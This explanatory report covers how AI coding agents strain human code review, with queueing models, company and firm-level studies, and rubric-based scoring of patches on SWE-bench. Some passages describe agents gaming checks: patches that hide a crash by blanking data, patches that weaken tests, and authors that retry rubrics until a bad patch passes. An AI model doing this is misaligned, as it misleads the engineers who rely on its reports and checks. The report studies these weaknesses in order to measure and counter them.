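Letting people wait longer doesn't solve that, since the wait would keep growing. To get back to a one-day turnaround, the team has to restore the gap of one between μ and λ. It can add a second reviewer, so that each gets nine pull requests a day. It can have the reviewer take less care, spending about half as long on each pull request to raise μ to 19. Or it can reduce coverage by sending only nine of the 18 to the reviewer and letting the rest merge some other way.

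If volume keeps growing, reducing coverage once isn't enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that an institution with fixed review capacity and steadily growing demand can keep its backlog bounded only if the share of submissions it admits to review falls towards zero. A company can delay this by hiring, but it would have to add reviewers as fast as the agents add code.

Some differences between real code review and the model make the problem worse. A pull request often comes back after the author has made changes, so one item may join the queue several times. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this rework and finds that AI can reduce the average human time per task while increasing the average wait, because a few failed tasks take up a lot of attention. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated changes at Google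 went through 1.24 times as many rounds of review as human-written ones and received 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before submitting. The AI-generated changes were also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

### How the company kept up

The company used all of these options to some degree, but it mainly reduced how much people reviewed and let automated reviewers take over.

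Waiting times did rise for a while. He and colleagues measured the time from a pull request's first commit to its merge or closure. Among merged pull requests, the 90th percentile, which only the slowest tenth exceed, rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026. It fell because fewer pull requests received a substantive review. Those that did remained slow. Their 90th percentile was about 63 hours before volume rose sharply, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

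Adding reviewers accounts for about three quarters of the growth in substantive review. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each commenting as often as before, the 39 substantive reviews in the table above would have become about 59, compared with the estimated 65. To maintain the original share, which would have taken 121 substantive reviews, the company would have needed about three times as many reviewers, or each reviewer would have had to comment about twice as often.

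It isn't clear why they didn't comment more often, since a person could manage far more than three commented reviews a month. The reviewers were also developers, and many were producing more code of their own. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so time spent reviewing a colleague's code didn't raise the reviewer's own count. Review capacity in this case probably depended more on how people divided their time than on how fast they could read.

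The doubling of silent approvals per reviewer suggests that reviewers also took less care, but this is harder to establish because the records don't show whether a silent approval followed ten minutes of reading or ten seconds.

### Merges, reverts and later fixes

He and colleagues found little change in three indicators of quality as human review declined. If review had been catching many serious faults, we might expect quality to have suffered.

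The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers point out that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because reviewers and automated checks decide what merges. If they become more lenient, bad changes merge along with good ones and the rate can stay high.

The share of pull requests that are reverts is more informative. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. The revert share stayed roughly flat, but with 3.1 times as many pull requests, that means about three times as many reverts.

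For the third indicator, the researchers checked how often developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of having a pull request merged. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written pull requests than after others. But the same developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The difference between the two figures was too small to distinguish from chance, and the same was true over 14 days.

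This last test compares AI-written code with other code after the mandate, when the company had already changed how it reviewed both. If thinner review had let more faults through in both, the comparison wouldn't show it. The test also misses bugs that someone else fixed or that took more than two weeks to surface. The researchers call the result suggestive because they had no data on which files each change touched, so they couldn't link a fix to the change it repaired.

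For a given developer at April 2026 levels of AI use, pull requests that fix bugs rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests and 1.4-fold for reverts. Without access to the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. Some of the rise may come from AI tools writing more consistent pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to identify.

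### Was human review catching much?

A flat revert share could mean that the missing human review hadn't been preventing many reverts. Suppose coverage falls from 0.89 to 0.68 and nothing else changes. Under the formula from the first section, the share of bad changes that pass rises by about 19% if human reviewers stop half of the bad changes they see, but by about 2% if they stop only one in ten. A 2% rise would be almost impossible to notice in a company's records.

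*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, goes further, arguing that human review becomes a rushed formality when agents write the code, and that agents can now serve every purpose of review at least as well as people. If that is right, the company gave up very little. The flat revert share is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it.

The revert share could have stayed flat even if the earlier human reviewers had been quite effective. Automated review expanded as human review shrank, so the bots may have caught the faults that people used to catch. The coding models also improved over the period, so fewer changes may have been bad to begin with.

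The measurement may also be too coarse to detect a moderate decline. If reverts were 2% of pull requests, a 19% increase would bring them to about 2.4%. In the researchers' developer-level model, the revert rate was 0.3 percentage points higher after the mandate and 0.4 points lower after a developer adopted AI, but neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level. These estimates are too uncertain to rule out an increase large enough to matter.

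### Damage that nobody reverts

Reverts also capture only some kinds of harm. A developer reverts a change when somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and can still remove the change without breaking later work. A crash on release day often meets all three conditions, but a slightly slow function or a third copy of code that should exist once may meet none.

*ReDef* (2025) found that reverts made up only about 13% of fix-related commits across 22 software projects, so a count of reverts leaves out most of them. Many reverts also don't clearly indicate a defect. When the researchers screened a set of reverts for genuine defects, they discarded about half, mostly because the developers hadn't explained well enough why they undid the change.

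The Google study provides more direct evidence of slow damage. Tran and colleagues tracked 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026 and looked closely at those in C++, a language common in software that has to run fast. Developers reverted AI-generated changes at about 0.9 times the rate of human-written ones. But over the year, the computing power used by functions written mostly by AI grew by about 31%, compared with 25% for functions written mostly by people, and their memory use grew by 36%, compared with 25%. Automatic checks also found unnecessary copying of data in AI-generated code at 1.39 times the human rate, and problems with how files depend on each other at 1.15 times.

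A rise of a few percent in computing costs is unlikely to make anyone revert a change, but it is expensive for a company of Google's size. The result shows that revert rates can look good while the code gets worse in other ways. It doesn't show that more human review would have prevented this, because Google's reviewers examined these changes and left more blocking comments on the AI-generated ones.

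*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests on GitHub that had drawn no comments or discussion, which makes them closer to the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company. Among OpenAI Codex's pull requests, 29.8% of those accepted increased the number of code quality issues, compared with 46.6% of those rejected. Across all the agents in the study, though, a pull request's effect on code quality issues did not predict whether the project would accept it. Projects were therefore merging, without any discussion, many changes that added such issues.

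Review also teaches people how their colleagues' code works, which no measure of code quality captures. The share of pull requests with no human reviewer rose from about one in nine at the start of the study to about one in three by the end. When an agent writes the change and no colleague reads it, the nominal author may be the only person who knows anything about it, and may not know much. The harm would appear later, when something breaks and nobody knows where to look. He and colleagues had no way to measure this harm.

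There is stronger evidence that reverts don't reveal slow damage than that human review was useless. Both could be true, though. If hurried reviewers were already missing most crashes and most maintenance problems, dropping their reviews would do little harm beyond the lost understanding.

He and colleagues advise companies not to judge such a program by merged pull requests alone, but also to track waiting times, queue length and revert or incident rates. This company would have seen a warning in its waiting times in 2025, but not in its revert share, which stayed flat while review was changing a great deal. A company that wants to know what it has lost could draw a random sample of merged changes that no one commented on, pay experienced developers to examine them without time pressure, and count the faults they find. It could then do the same for changes that received a substantive review,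 allowing for people's tendency to comment on the harder ones.

### Limits of a single company's records

Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, rather than being randomly assigned, and the most productive ones may have used it most. He and colleagues therefore treat the direction of the throughput effect as well supported and its exact size as uncertain. Methods that compare new adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give smaller estimates, one of which is not statistically significant.

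The review figures support weaker conclusions about cause. They track one company over time, with no comparison group, and the researchers only describe them. The growth in AI-written code, the pressure of the target and the arrival of automated reviewers all came at about the same time, so any of them could have reduced human review. A company with good automated reviewers might cut back on human review even if its queues were short.

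The company was also unusually well placed to try doubling its pull requests, because it was enthusiastic about AI, paid for as much of it as developers wanted and had a lot of recent code. In repositories created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and not statistically significant, so a company with mostly old code might see a smaller increase in pull requests and less strain on its reviewers.

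The revert result may also depend on the tool. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers in public projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of the human commits in the same comparison, but that another agent, OpenHands, had a revert rate 34% higher than people did. The decline in human review has some parallel in open-source AI projects, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase.

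## Code written and software finished across many firms

Merged pull requests, that company's target, are at least one step away from being software that people use. Two larger studies follow the work further. One tracks individual developers on GitHub, and the other compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times. In both, AI increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

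### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. It covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task unattended and submit a pull request.

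The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, because many people in a same-year comparison group might have been using AI privately. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
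|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% | +1,627.8% |
| Files | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% | +290.2% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% | +178.6% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% | +148.3% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% | +52.9% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | none estimated | +30.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a 180% increase in commits, is the sum in the third row. It combines people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025, so it doesn't describe one group of developers moving through all three generations. Every figure is also an average of individual percentage changes, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the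 most active.

People may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of about 23%. Busy periods could therefore account for some of the 109% increase with interactive agents, but probably not most of it.

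The effect on releases is less certain. The researchers could include only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters. Releases rose by 29% in that group. For Codex and GitHub's interactive agent, the estimates were 0.2% and 1.3%, neither distinguishable from zero.

### Why a slow human stage limits the whole

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as review, coordination and design decisions. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, so more of one is useless without more of the other. As σ rises, extra code can make up for more of the missing human effort.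 The researchers' best fit is 0.25, much closer to fixed proportions than to easy substitution.

If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight of the earlier stage's output, θ, is estimated at 0.75. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3, so doubling the code multiplies the next stage's output by (0.75 ÷ 8 + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.43.

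For a team that now writes ten changes a week and finishes all of them, the model predicts:

| Changes written per week | Finished if σ = 0 | Finished if σ = 0.25 | Finished if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.9 | 56.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 15.9 | Unlimited |

At the estimated value, going from 20 changes a week to 100 adds fewer than two finished ones, and no amount of further code adds much more. The losses also accumulate over the five steps from lines of code to releases. Applying the formula five times gives at most 9.5% more releases, even with unlimited code. Interactive agents exceeded that limit, which fits the researchers' view that they also help at later stages, for example by summarizing a change for its reviewer.

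The 0.25 is a rough estimate. The researchers fitted it and θ to the autocomplete results alone and assumed both are the same at every stage. They call the model highly stylized and the exercise suggestive. The estimate also doesn't isolate review. Someone working alone on a public project may have no reviewer, but still has to decide what to build and when it is ready.

### More code, somewhat more finished work

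Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, study companies instead of individuals. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data link code on GitHub to issues in Jira, where teams list their tasks. Teams resolve an issue once the work is live, so resolved issues are a reasonable measure of finished work.

Like He and colleagues, Chen and Stratton compare earlier and later adopters of AI, but the adopters they study are firms. The firms adopted AI at different times partly because legal and security approval took longer at some than at others. The comparison is valid if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way.

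Press coverage in October relied on a version of the paper dated 4 August. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the results of a new version, dated 14 November. These are the effects of adopting agents in each:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
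| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The most important change is that the November estimate of the increase in resolved issues is above 12%, which the August estimates had ruled out. Agents may have improved in the five additional months, although the set of firms also changed. The evidence no longer safely supports the claim that agents produce more code but no more finished work. But pull requests still grew much faster than resolved issues, so firms now open about 19% more pull requests for each issue they resolve.

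The increases in code are much smaller than on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that adopted agents, including people who hardly use them.

### Too few reviewers, or drafts that need more correction?

Both studies point to human work after the code is written, but people disagree about why it is slow. One view is that reviewers lack time. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that checking has become the constraint because people read no faster than before. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders described by Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review. If this view is right, the remedy is to put more people on the late stages, as Demirer suggests in an interview with Eastwood,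 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The other view is that agents' drafts need more correction. Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) argues this from the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper. After firms adopted agents, reviewers requested changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, while pull request size didn't change significantly. The article concludes that adding reviewers may address the wrong cause.

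Output figures can't settle this. A team with ten hours for review, at half an hour per change, gets through 20 changes. It gets through only ten if it loses half its reviewing hours, and also if each change takes twice as long to put right. The review records are more informative:

| Measure | If reviewers lack time | If drafts need more correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before review starts | Longer | Longer, because earlier reviews take more time |
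| Reviewer's hours on a change of a given size | Same or fewer | More |
| Rounds of revision | Same or fewer | More |

The comparison has to hold size constant, since larger changes need more review even if the code is just as good.

In Chen and Stratton's November data, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, which either explanation could account for. The near doubling in requested changes is better evidence for the second explanation, since hurried reviewers would probably send back less. In the August figures, for every 100 pull requests before adoption, 13 came back with requested changes. After adoption there were 123, and about 31 came back, so the number that passed without such a request grew only from 87 to 92.

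Two other figures seem to support the second explanation but are harder to interpret. Active review, the time after a reviewer starts, took 58.5% longer. If reviewers had spent all that time reading, total reviewing hours would have more than doubled, because there were also 35.7% more pull requests. But Chen and Stratton estimate that review labor rose by only 43.4%, or about 6% per pull request. Active review probably includes time when the author is revising or the reviewer is busy with something else, so a shortage of reviewers would lengthen it too.

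AI tools may also have written the extra review comments. According to Pipeline Mag, they wrote 23.3% of review comments in the August data. If the 35% increase includes those comments, every 100 earlier comments became 135, and people wrote about 104 of them.

The evidence on the size of changes conflicts. Changes stayed about the same size at Chen and Stratton's firms, but the median pull request grew at the company He and colleagues studied. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from another analytics vendor, Faros AI, whose customers with high AI adoption had pull requests that were 154% larger and took 91% longer to review. Demirer and colleagues estimate that lines of code rose 741% and pull requests 66% with interactive agents, which suggests larger changes, although not every line goes through a pull request. They didn't measure waiting times or rounds of revision.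 Where changes are growing, longer reviews don't show that the code is worse.

Requests for changes could also rise because reviewers have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. A firm could test this by asking reviewers to judge a mix of old and new pull requests without telling them who wrote each one or when. If reviewers sent back equal shares of the old and new requests, stricter standards would be the more likely explanation.

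Reviewers at these firms seem to be short of time partly because more of the work comes back to them. Adding reviewers would still shorten the queue, though better drafts might do so and cost less. But reviewers are hard to add. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. The same junior engineer had only one colleague with permission to approve changes to their project, and that person looked at the work about once a week. Hiring wouldn't help there until the new person had learned the code and had permission to approve changes.

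### When a gate should return more work

If an approval gate works, reviewers should reject more code when more faulty code arrives. In the November results, pull requests rose much more than finished work, while the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff infers that reviewers were catching the additional faults. Two days before publishing this argument, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it with little scrutiny, but withdrew that claim after reading the paper.

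The typical firm in these data seems to have responded differently from the company in He and colleagues' study, where the share of pull requests with written comments fell. That company's target gave people a reason to hurry reviews, and Woodruff suggests that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

Stable bug reports are weak evidence that the gate works. They would also stay level if the agents' code were as sound as before and reviewers were sending it back over taste. Bug reports may miss serious failures, and the paper has no data on outages. The gap between pull requests and finished issues could also have causes other than reviewers catching faults, such as developers abandoning more pull requests or splitting one issue across several. To find out, a firm could sample returned pull requests and count how many of the requested changes corrected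 a real fault.

Firms have a strong incentive to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by making approval easier. A shorter time to approval would not show whether reviewers had become more efficient or less careful.

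### Lines, tasks and releases as measures

Neither study assigned AI tools at random. A firm that adopts agents may reorganize its teams or tighten its review rules at the same time, and the estimates would include the effects of those changes.

Lines of code overstate the gains in output, because agents tend to write longer code for the same job. Counting resolved issues is better, but issues vary in size, and the count would understate progress if teams with agents took on bigger tasks. In the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue should take and found no change in the average predicted time. Their analysis doesn't cover small repairs that developers make without opening an issue, which may be more common now that an agent can do them in minutes.

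A release can contain one bug fix or a year's work, and companies that update a website many times a day may never publish a formal release. Releases also take time, so some software that developers started with agents may have come out after the researchers stopped counting.

Released software may still have hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues found that Apple's App Store was adding about 100,000 apps a month by April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before agents became common. Total ratings for new apps in their first three months were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find and try so many.

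## A rubric for code changes checked against tests

Counts of pull requests, issues and releases don't show whether a particular change is good. A rubric can help, even where nobody has written tests. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI had one agent write a rubric for each task and a second model use it to score candidate patches (proposed code edits). In November 2026, researchers at Faros AI, the analytics vendor from the last section, compared such scores with test results for 7,291 patches.

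### How an agent writes the rubric

The agent starts with a description of the problem and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It has 30 turns to search and read the files. It can't see the human fix, the project's history or the tests later used to check whether a patch works. It then writes criteria on four axes.

| Axis | What the criteria ask | Number |
|---|---|---|
| File change | Are the edits in the right places, and no larger than necessary? | 4–8 |
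| Match to the request | Does the patch do what the description asks? | 3–6 |
| Integrity | Does it avoid weakening tests, mass renaming and new dependencies? | 3–6 |
| Runtime behavior | Does the code look as if it will behave correctly when it runs? | 3–6 |

Each criterion has to cover a single point and make sense on its own, because the judge sees only the problem description, the patch and the rubric.

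Reading the repository makes the criteria more specific. For a fault in how a documentation tool displays keyboard shortcuts, a model given only the description wrote a criterion requiring a change to the file "that contains HTML generation logic". The agent that had searched the repository wrote one requiring a change to the KeyboardTransform class in transforms.py. A judge can check the second criterion much more easily, but a correct fix made elsewhere would fail it.

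The rubric score is again the weighted share of criteria met, S = Σwᵢsᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ, with weights wᵢ from 1 to 3 and marks sᵢ of 1 or 0. For example, an agent could stop the invoice export from crashing by leaving the address blank on every invoice, even for customers who have one.

| Axis | Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| File change | The patch edits only the invoice export code | 2 | 1 |
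| Match to the request | An invoice for a customer with no address exports without crashing | 3 | 1 |
| Match to the request | The address lines on that invoice are blank | 2 | 1 |
| Integrity | The patch weakens no existing test | 3 | 1 |
| Integrity | The patch adds no new library | 1 | 1 |
| Runtime behavior | Customers who have an address still get it on their invoices | 3 | 0 |

The patch scores S = (2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 0) ÷ 14 = 11 ÷ 14, or about 0.79. With a threshold of 0.7, it would pass, and the company's next invoices would all go out without addresses. The last criterion would need a weight of at least 5 to bring the score below 0.7, but the scale stops at 3.

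A patch that only corrected a typo in a comment in the export code would fix no bugs, but it would meet four of the six criteria and score 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64, because the rubric gives credit for what a patch leaves unchanged.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a different rule, used in a benchmark made by the AI company Cognition. Some criteria are marked as blockers, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. If the last criterion in the table were a blocker, the invoice patch would score 0 instead of 0.79. But this rule requires someone to decide in advance which faults should reduce the score to zero, and the open-source maintainers who built these tasks spent more than 40 hours on each. A good patch would also score zero if a single blocker were wrongly marked as failed.

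### The benchmark and its faulty tests

Both studies take their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people have since fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks the requested change. The other passed both before and after, so it checks that nothing else has broken.

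The people who fixed these issues wrote many of the tests to check their own fixes, so a different but correct fix may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three reviewing each task, and rejected 68.3% for unclear descriptions, unfair tests or other problems.

The screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. For example, one issue is a request for a diagram tool to show Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions.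 A patch that shows the type hints correctly still fails if it has no function of that name. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. But that is about 82 tasks, which would make at least 16% of the benchmark flawed. Epoch AI put the share at only 5% to 10%.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of these flaws and partly because the models it tested could reproduce some of the human fixes from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

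### Picking one patch out of sixteen

Raghavendra and colleagues had two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder, write 16 patches for each task. They then counted how often the patch with the highest rubric score passed the hidden tests, and compared this with the results of other ways of choosing a patch.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
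| By running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By asking a model whether the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfectly, using the hidden tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric achieved roughly 60% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. Much of that improvement doesn't depend on reading the repository. When the same model wrote rubrics from the description alone, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder.

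Even so, 46% of the Qwen3-Coder patches that the rubric ranked first failed the tests. For 34% of the tasks, none of the 16 patches passed, so a gate would have needed to reject them all.

Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7. To check whether the objections to these patches were useful, the researchers had GPT-5 label them for a sample of 100 tasks. It rated 54% as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It rated the other 46% as not useful because, for example, they demanded one particular way of making the fix, repeated another criterion or conflicted with the tests.

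One patch for the plotting library Matplotlib passed the tests but still deserved a low score. Matplotlib had been crashing when users saved a figure that contained a small inset plot. The patch prevented the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when calculating the layout, so the inset could end up in the wrong place. The rubric had a criterion about preserving the inset's position and size.

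The 54% is a weak estimate because GPT-5 had also marked the criteria as unmet, and no person checked its labels. If the estimate is about right, when a patch passes the tests but fails such a gate, the objection is worth acting on roughly half the time.

### How well the score orders patches

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the Faros researchers Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues collected the patches that 15 systems had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard between June 2024 and December 2025. About half of the patches passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric for each task, and GPT-5.4 judged every patch against it. Unlike Raghavendra and colleagues, the researchers told Claude to write only criteria that any correct fix could meet. They also hid the criteria's weights from the judge.

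Their rubrics are shorter, with a median of ten criteria. They base the target number on the length of the human fix: 8 criteria plus one for every 12 changed lines, up to 60. A team reviewing new work has no human fix to measure, but letting the agent choose the number made almost no difference in a small trial.

Faros has a commercial interest in the result. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, this kind of scoring is a core part of a platform that the company launched in September 2026 to help customers choose AI models. The researchers published the rubrics, the verdicts and a script that recomputes the results, and their paper lists several claims that the study doesn't establish.

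The main result is a mean AUROC of 0.826. For a single task, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ordering would give 1. The mean covers the 400 tasks that had both kinds of patch, and results varied widely among them. The rubric ordered the patches perfectly in 109 tasks and did no better than chance in 35.

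Gerek and colleagues tuned the instructions for writing rubrics on 85 of the tasks. The mean was slightly higher on the other 415, at 0.838, so the tuning doesn't explain the result.

A more serious worry is that the model writing the rubrics may have memorized the human fixes during training. If the rubrics only described those fixes, they would fail to recognize good patches written differently. The researchers therefore separated the passing patches that closely resembled the human fix from those that didn't. By one measure of resemblance, AUROC was 0.872 for the similar patches and 0.763 for the others. The score therefore still separates good patches from bad ones when the good patches don't closely resemble the human fix, though less well.

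The integrity criteria contributed little. On their own they gave an AUROC of 0.583, while each of the other three axes gave between 0.76 and 0.78. Like passing patches, failing ones mostly leave the tests and dependencies alone, as the typo patch does in the invoice example.

### Turning the score into a gate

AUROC compares patches for the same task, scored with the same rubric. A gate applies one fixed threshold to every patch, although each task has its own rubric and some are harsher than others. Gerek and colleagues set no threshold and warn that raw scores are comparable only within a single rubric. Their figures still give a rough idea of what a threshold would do.

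| Threshold | Human fixes rejected | Failing patches let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.4% | about 50% |
| 0.74 | about 25% | between 18% and 50% |
| 0.84 | between 25% and 50% | 17.9% |
| 0.88 | about 50% | at most 17.9% |

The projects' maintainers accepted all 500 human fixes, but 47 of them scored below 0.5. Rejecting an accepted fix isn't always a mistake, because it can still have faults. But few teams would keep a gate that rejected a quarter of the changes their maintainers would accept.

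The third threshold is the average score of the passing patches, 0.836. Of the 3,606 failing patches, 645 scored at least that much, so a gate set there would detect about 82% of the failing patches. Without a gate, 49% of the patches merged from this collection would be failing ones. With the gate, that share would fall to between 16% and 26%. (The range comes from the published distribution of passing scores, which doesn't show exactly how many fell below 0.836.) This is a substantial improvement, but many teams would still not accept it as the only check before a merge.

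### Why strong agents are harder to judge

The collection includes many weak systems, whose failures are fairly easy to recognize. The weakest solved 25% of its tasks, and its passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than its failing ones. The strongest, an agent from the company Sonar that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, solved 79%, and its gap was only 0.062.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the scores of passing and failing patches follow bell curves with the standard deviations they have in the whole collection (0.182 and 0.286), then the chance that a random passing patch outscores a random failing one is

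Φ(gap ÷ √(0.182² + 0.286²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the collection as a whole, the gap is 0.323 and the formula gives 0.83, close to the measured AUROC. It gives 0.92 for the weakest system and 0.57 for the strongest, which is only a little better than guessing. The true figure for the strongest may be higher if its scores are less spread out than the collection's, but a threshold would have trouble separating its good patches from its bad ones.

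One reason for the small gap is that strong agents' failures come closer to working. Of the weakest system's failing patches, 3.8% passed at least one of the tests for the requested change, compared with 29.8% of the strongest system's. Ranking the 15 systems by the average score of their failing patches gives almost the same order as ranking them by tasks solved, with a correlation of 0.968. That makes the score useful for comparing agents, which is the main use Gerek and colleagues propose. At an approval gate, it means that a better agent's failing patches are more likely to get through.

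The faulty tests may also account for some of it. Sonar's agent failed 104 tasks, including the 65 that none of the 15 systems solved, and OpenAI's audit suggests that flawed tests are common among the hardest tasks. Some of those 104 patches may be correct and deserve their high scores. Experienced developers could settle this by examining the patches, but the paper reports no such check.

Agents have improved since December 2025, so the gap on tasks like these may now be even smaller. Their failures might be easier to spot again on harder work.

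### What a score costs and how much it varies

Writing a rubric cost $0.25 at the median, and judging one patch against it cost about half a cent. Without prompt caching, which makes rereading the same text cheaper, the rubric would have cost about $1.16. Raghavendra and colleagues report similar costs for rubrics and about twice as much for having an agent write tests.

The half-cent figure applies when comparing many attempts at the same task. At a gate, each pull request is usually a new task and needs its own rubric, which brings the total to about 25.5 cents per pull request. At the company that doubled its pull requests, where the average developer opened 44 a month, that would be about $11 per developer per month. The real cost would probably be somewhat higher, because the company's median pull request changed 61 lines, while the median human fix in the benchmark changed only seven.

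To measure how stable the scores are, Gerek and colleagues had the judge score 400 patches five times with the same rubrics. The standard deviation of a patch's scores averaged 0.02, and 275 patches got exactly the same score every time. They also had the agent write three separate rubrics for each task. The standard deviation between rubrics was 0.08, four times as large, and the scores two rubrics gave a patch differed by about 0.11 on average.

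With a threshold of 0.7, a patch that scores 0.75 could therefore easily fail if the agent had written a different rubric. If a rejected author, human or agent, can ask for a new rubric, some bad patches will pass after repeated attempts. Averaging the scores from three rubrics would roughly triple the cost, but it would reduce the standard deviation from 0.08 to about 0.05 if their errors are independent.

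Scores also depend on the judge's settings. When Gerek and colleagues let the judge reason before answering, average scores changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. A team that changes its judge would have to choose its threshold again.

### Why rubrics and tests disagree

Sometimes the test is at fault. In one task from the web framework Django, a date form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. Thirteen of the 15 systems extended the form's existing error handling to return the same kind of fallback text as for any other invalid date. Nine of those patches changed nothing outside the relevant file, and each received a perfect rubric score. All nine failed because the test requires the exact text "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the issue.

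A bad patch can also pass the tests. In another Django task, a patch broke how the framework groups database results when a developer has specified a sort order, and no test covered that case. The rubric had a criterion for it, which the judge correctly marked as unmet, and the patch scored 0.083. But most of the lost points came from other criteria. Some required the same method as the human fix, and the judge marked others as unmet although the patch arguably met them.

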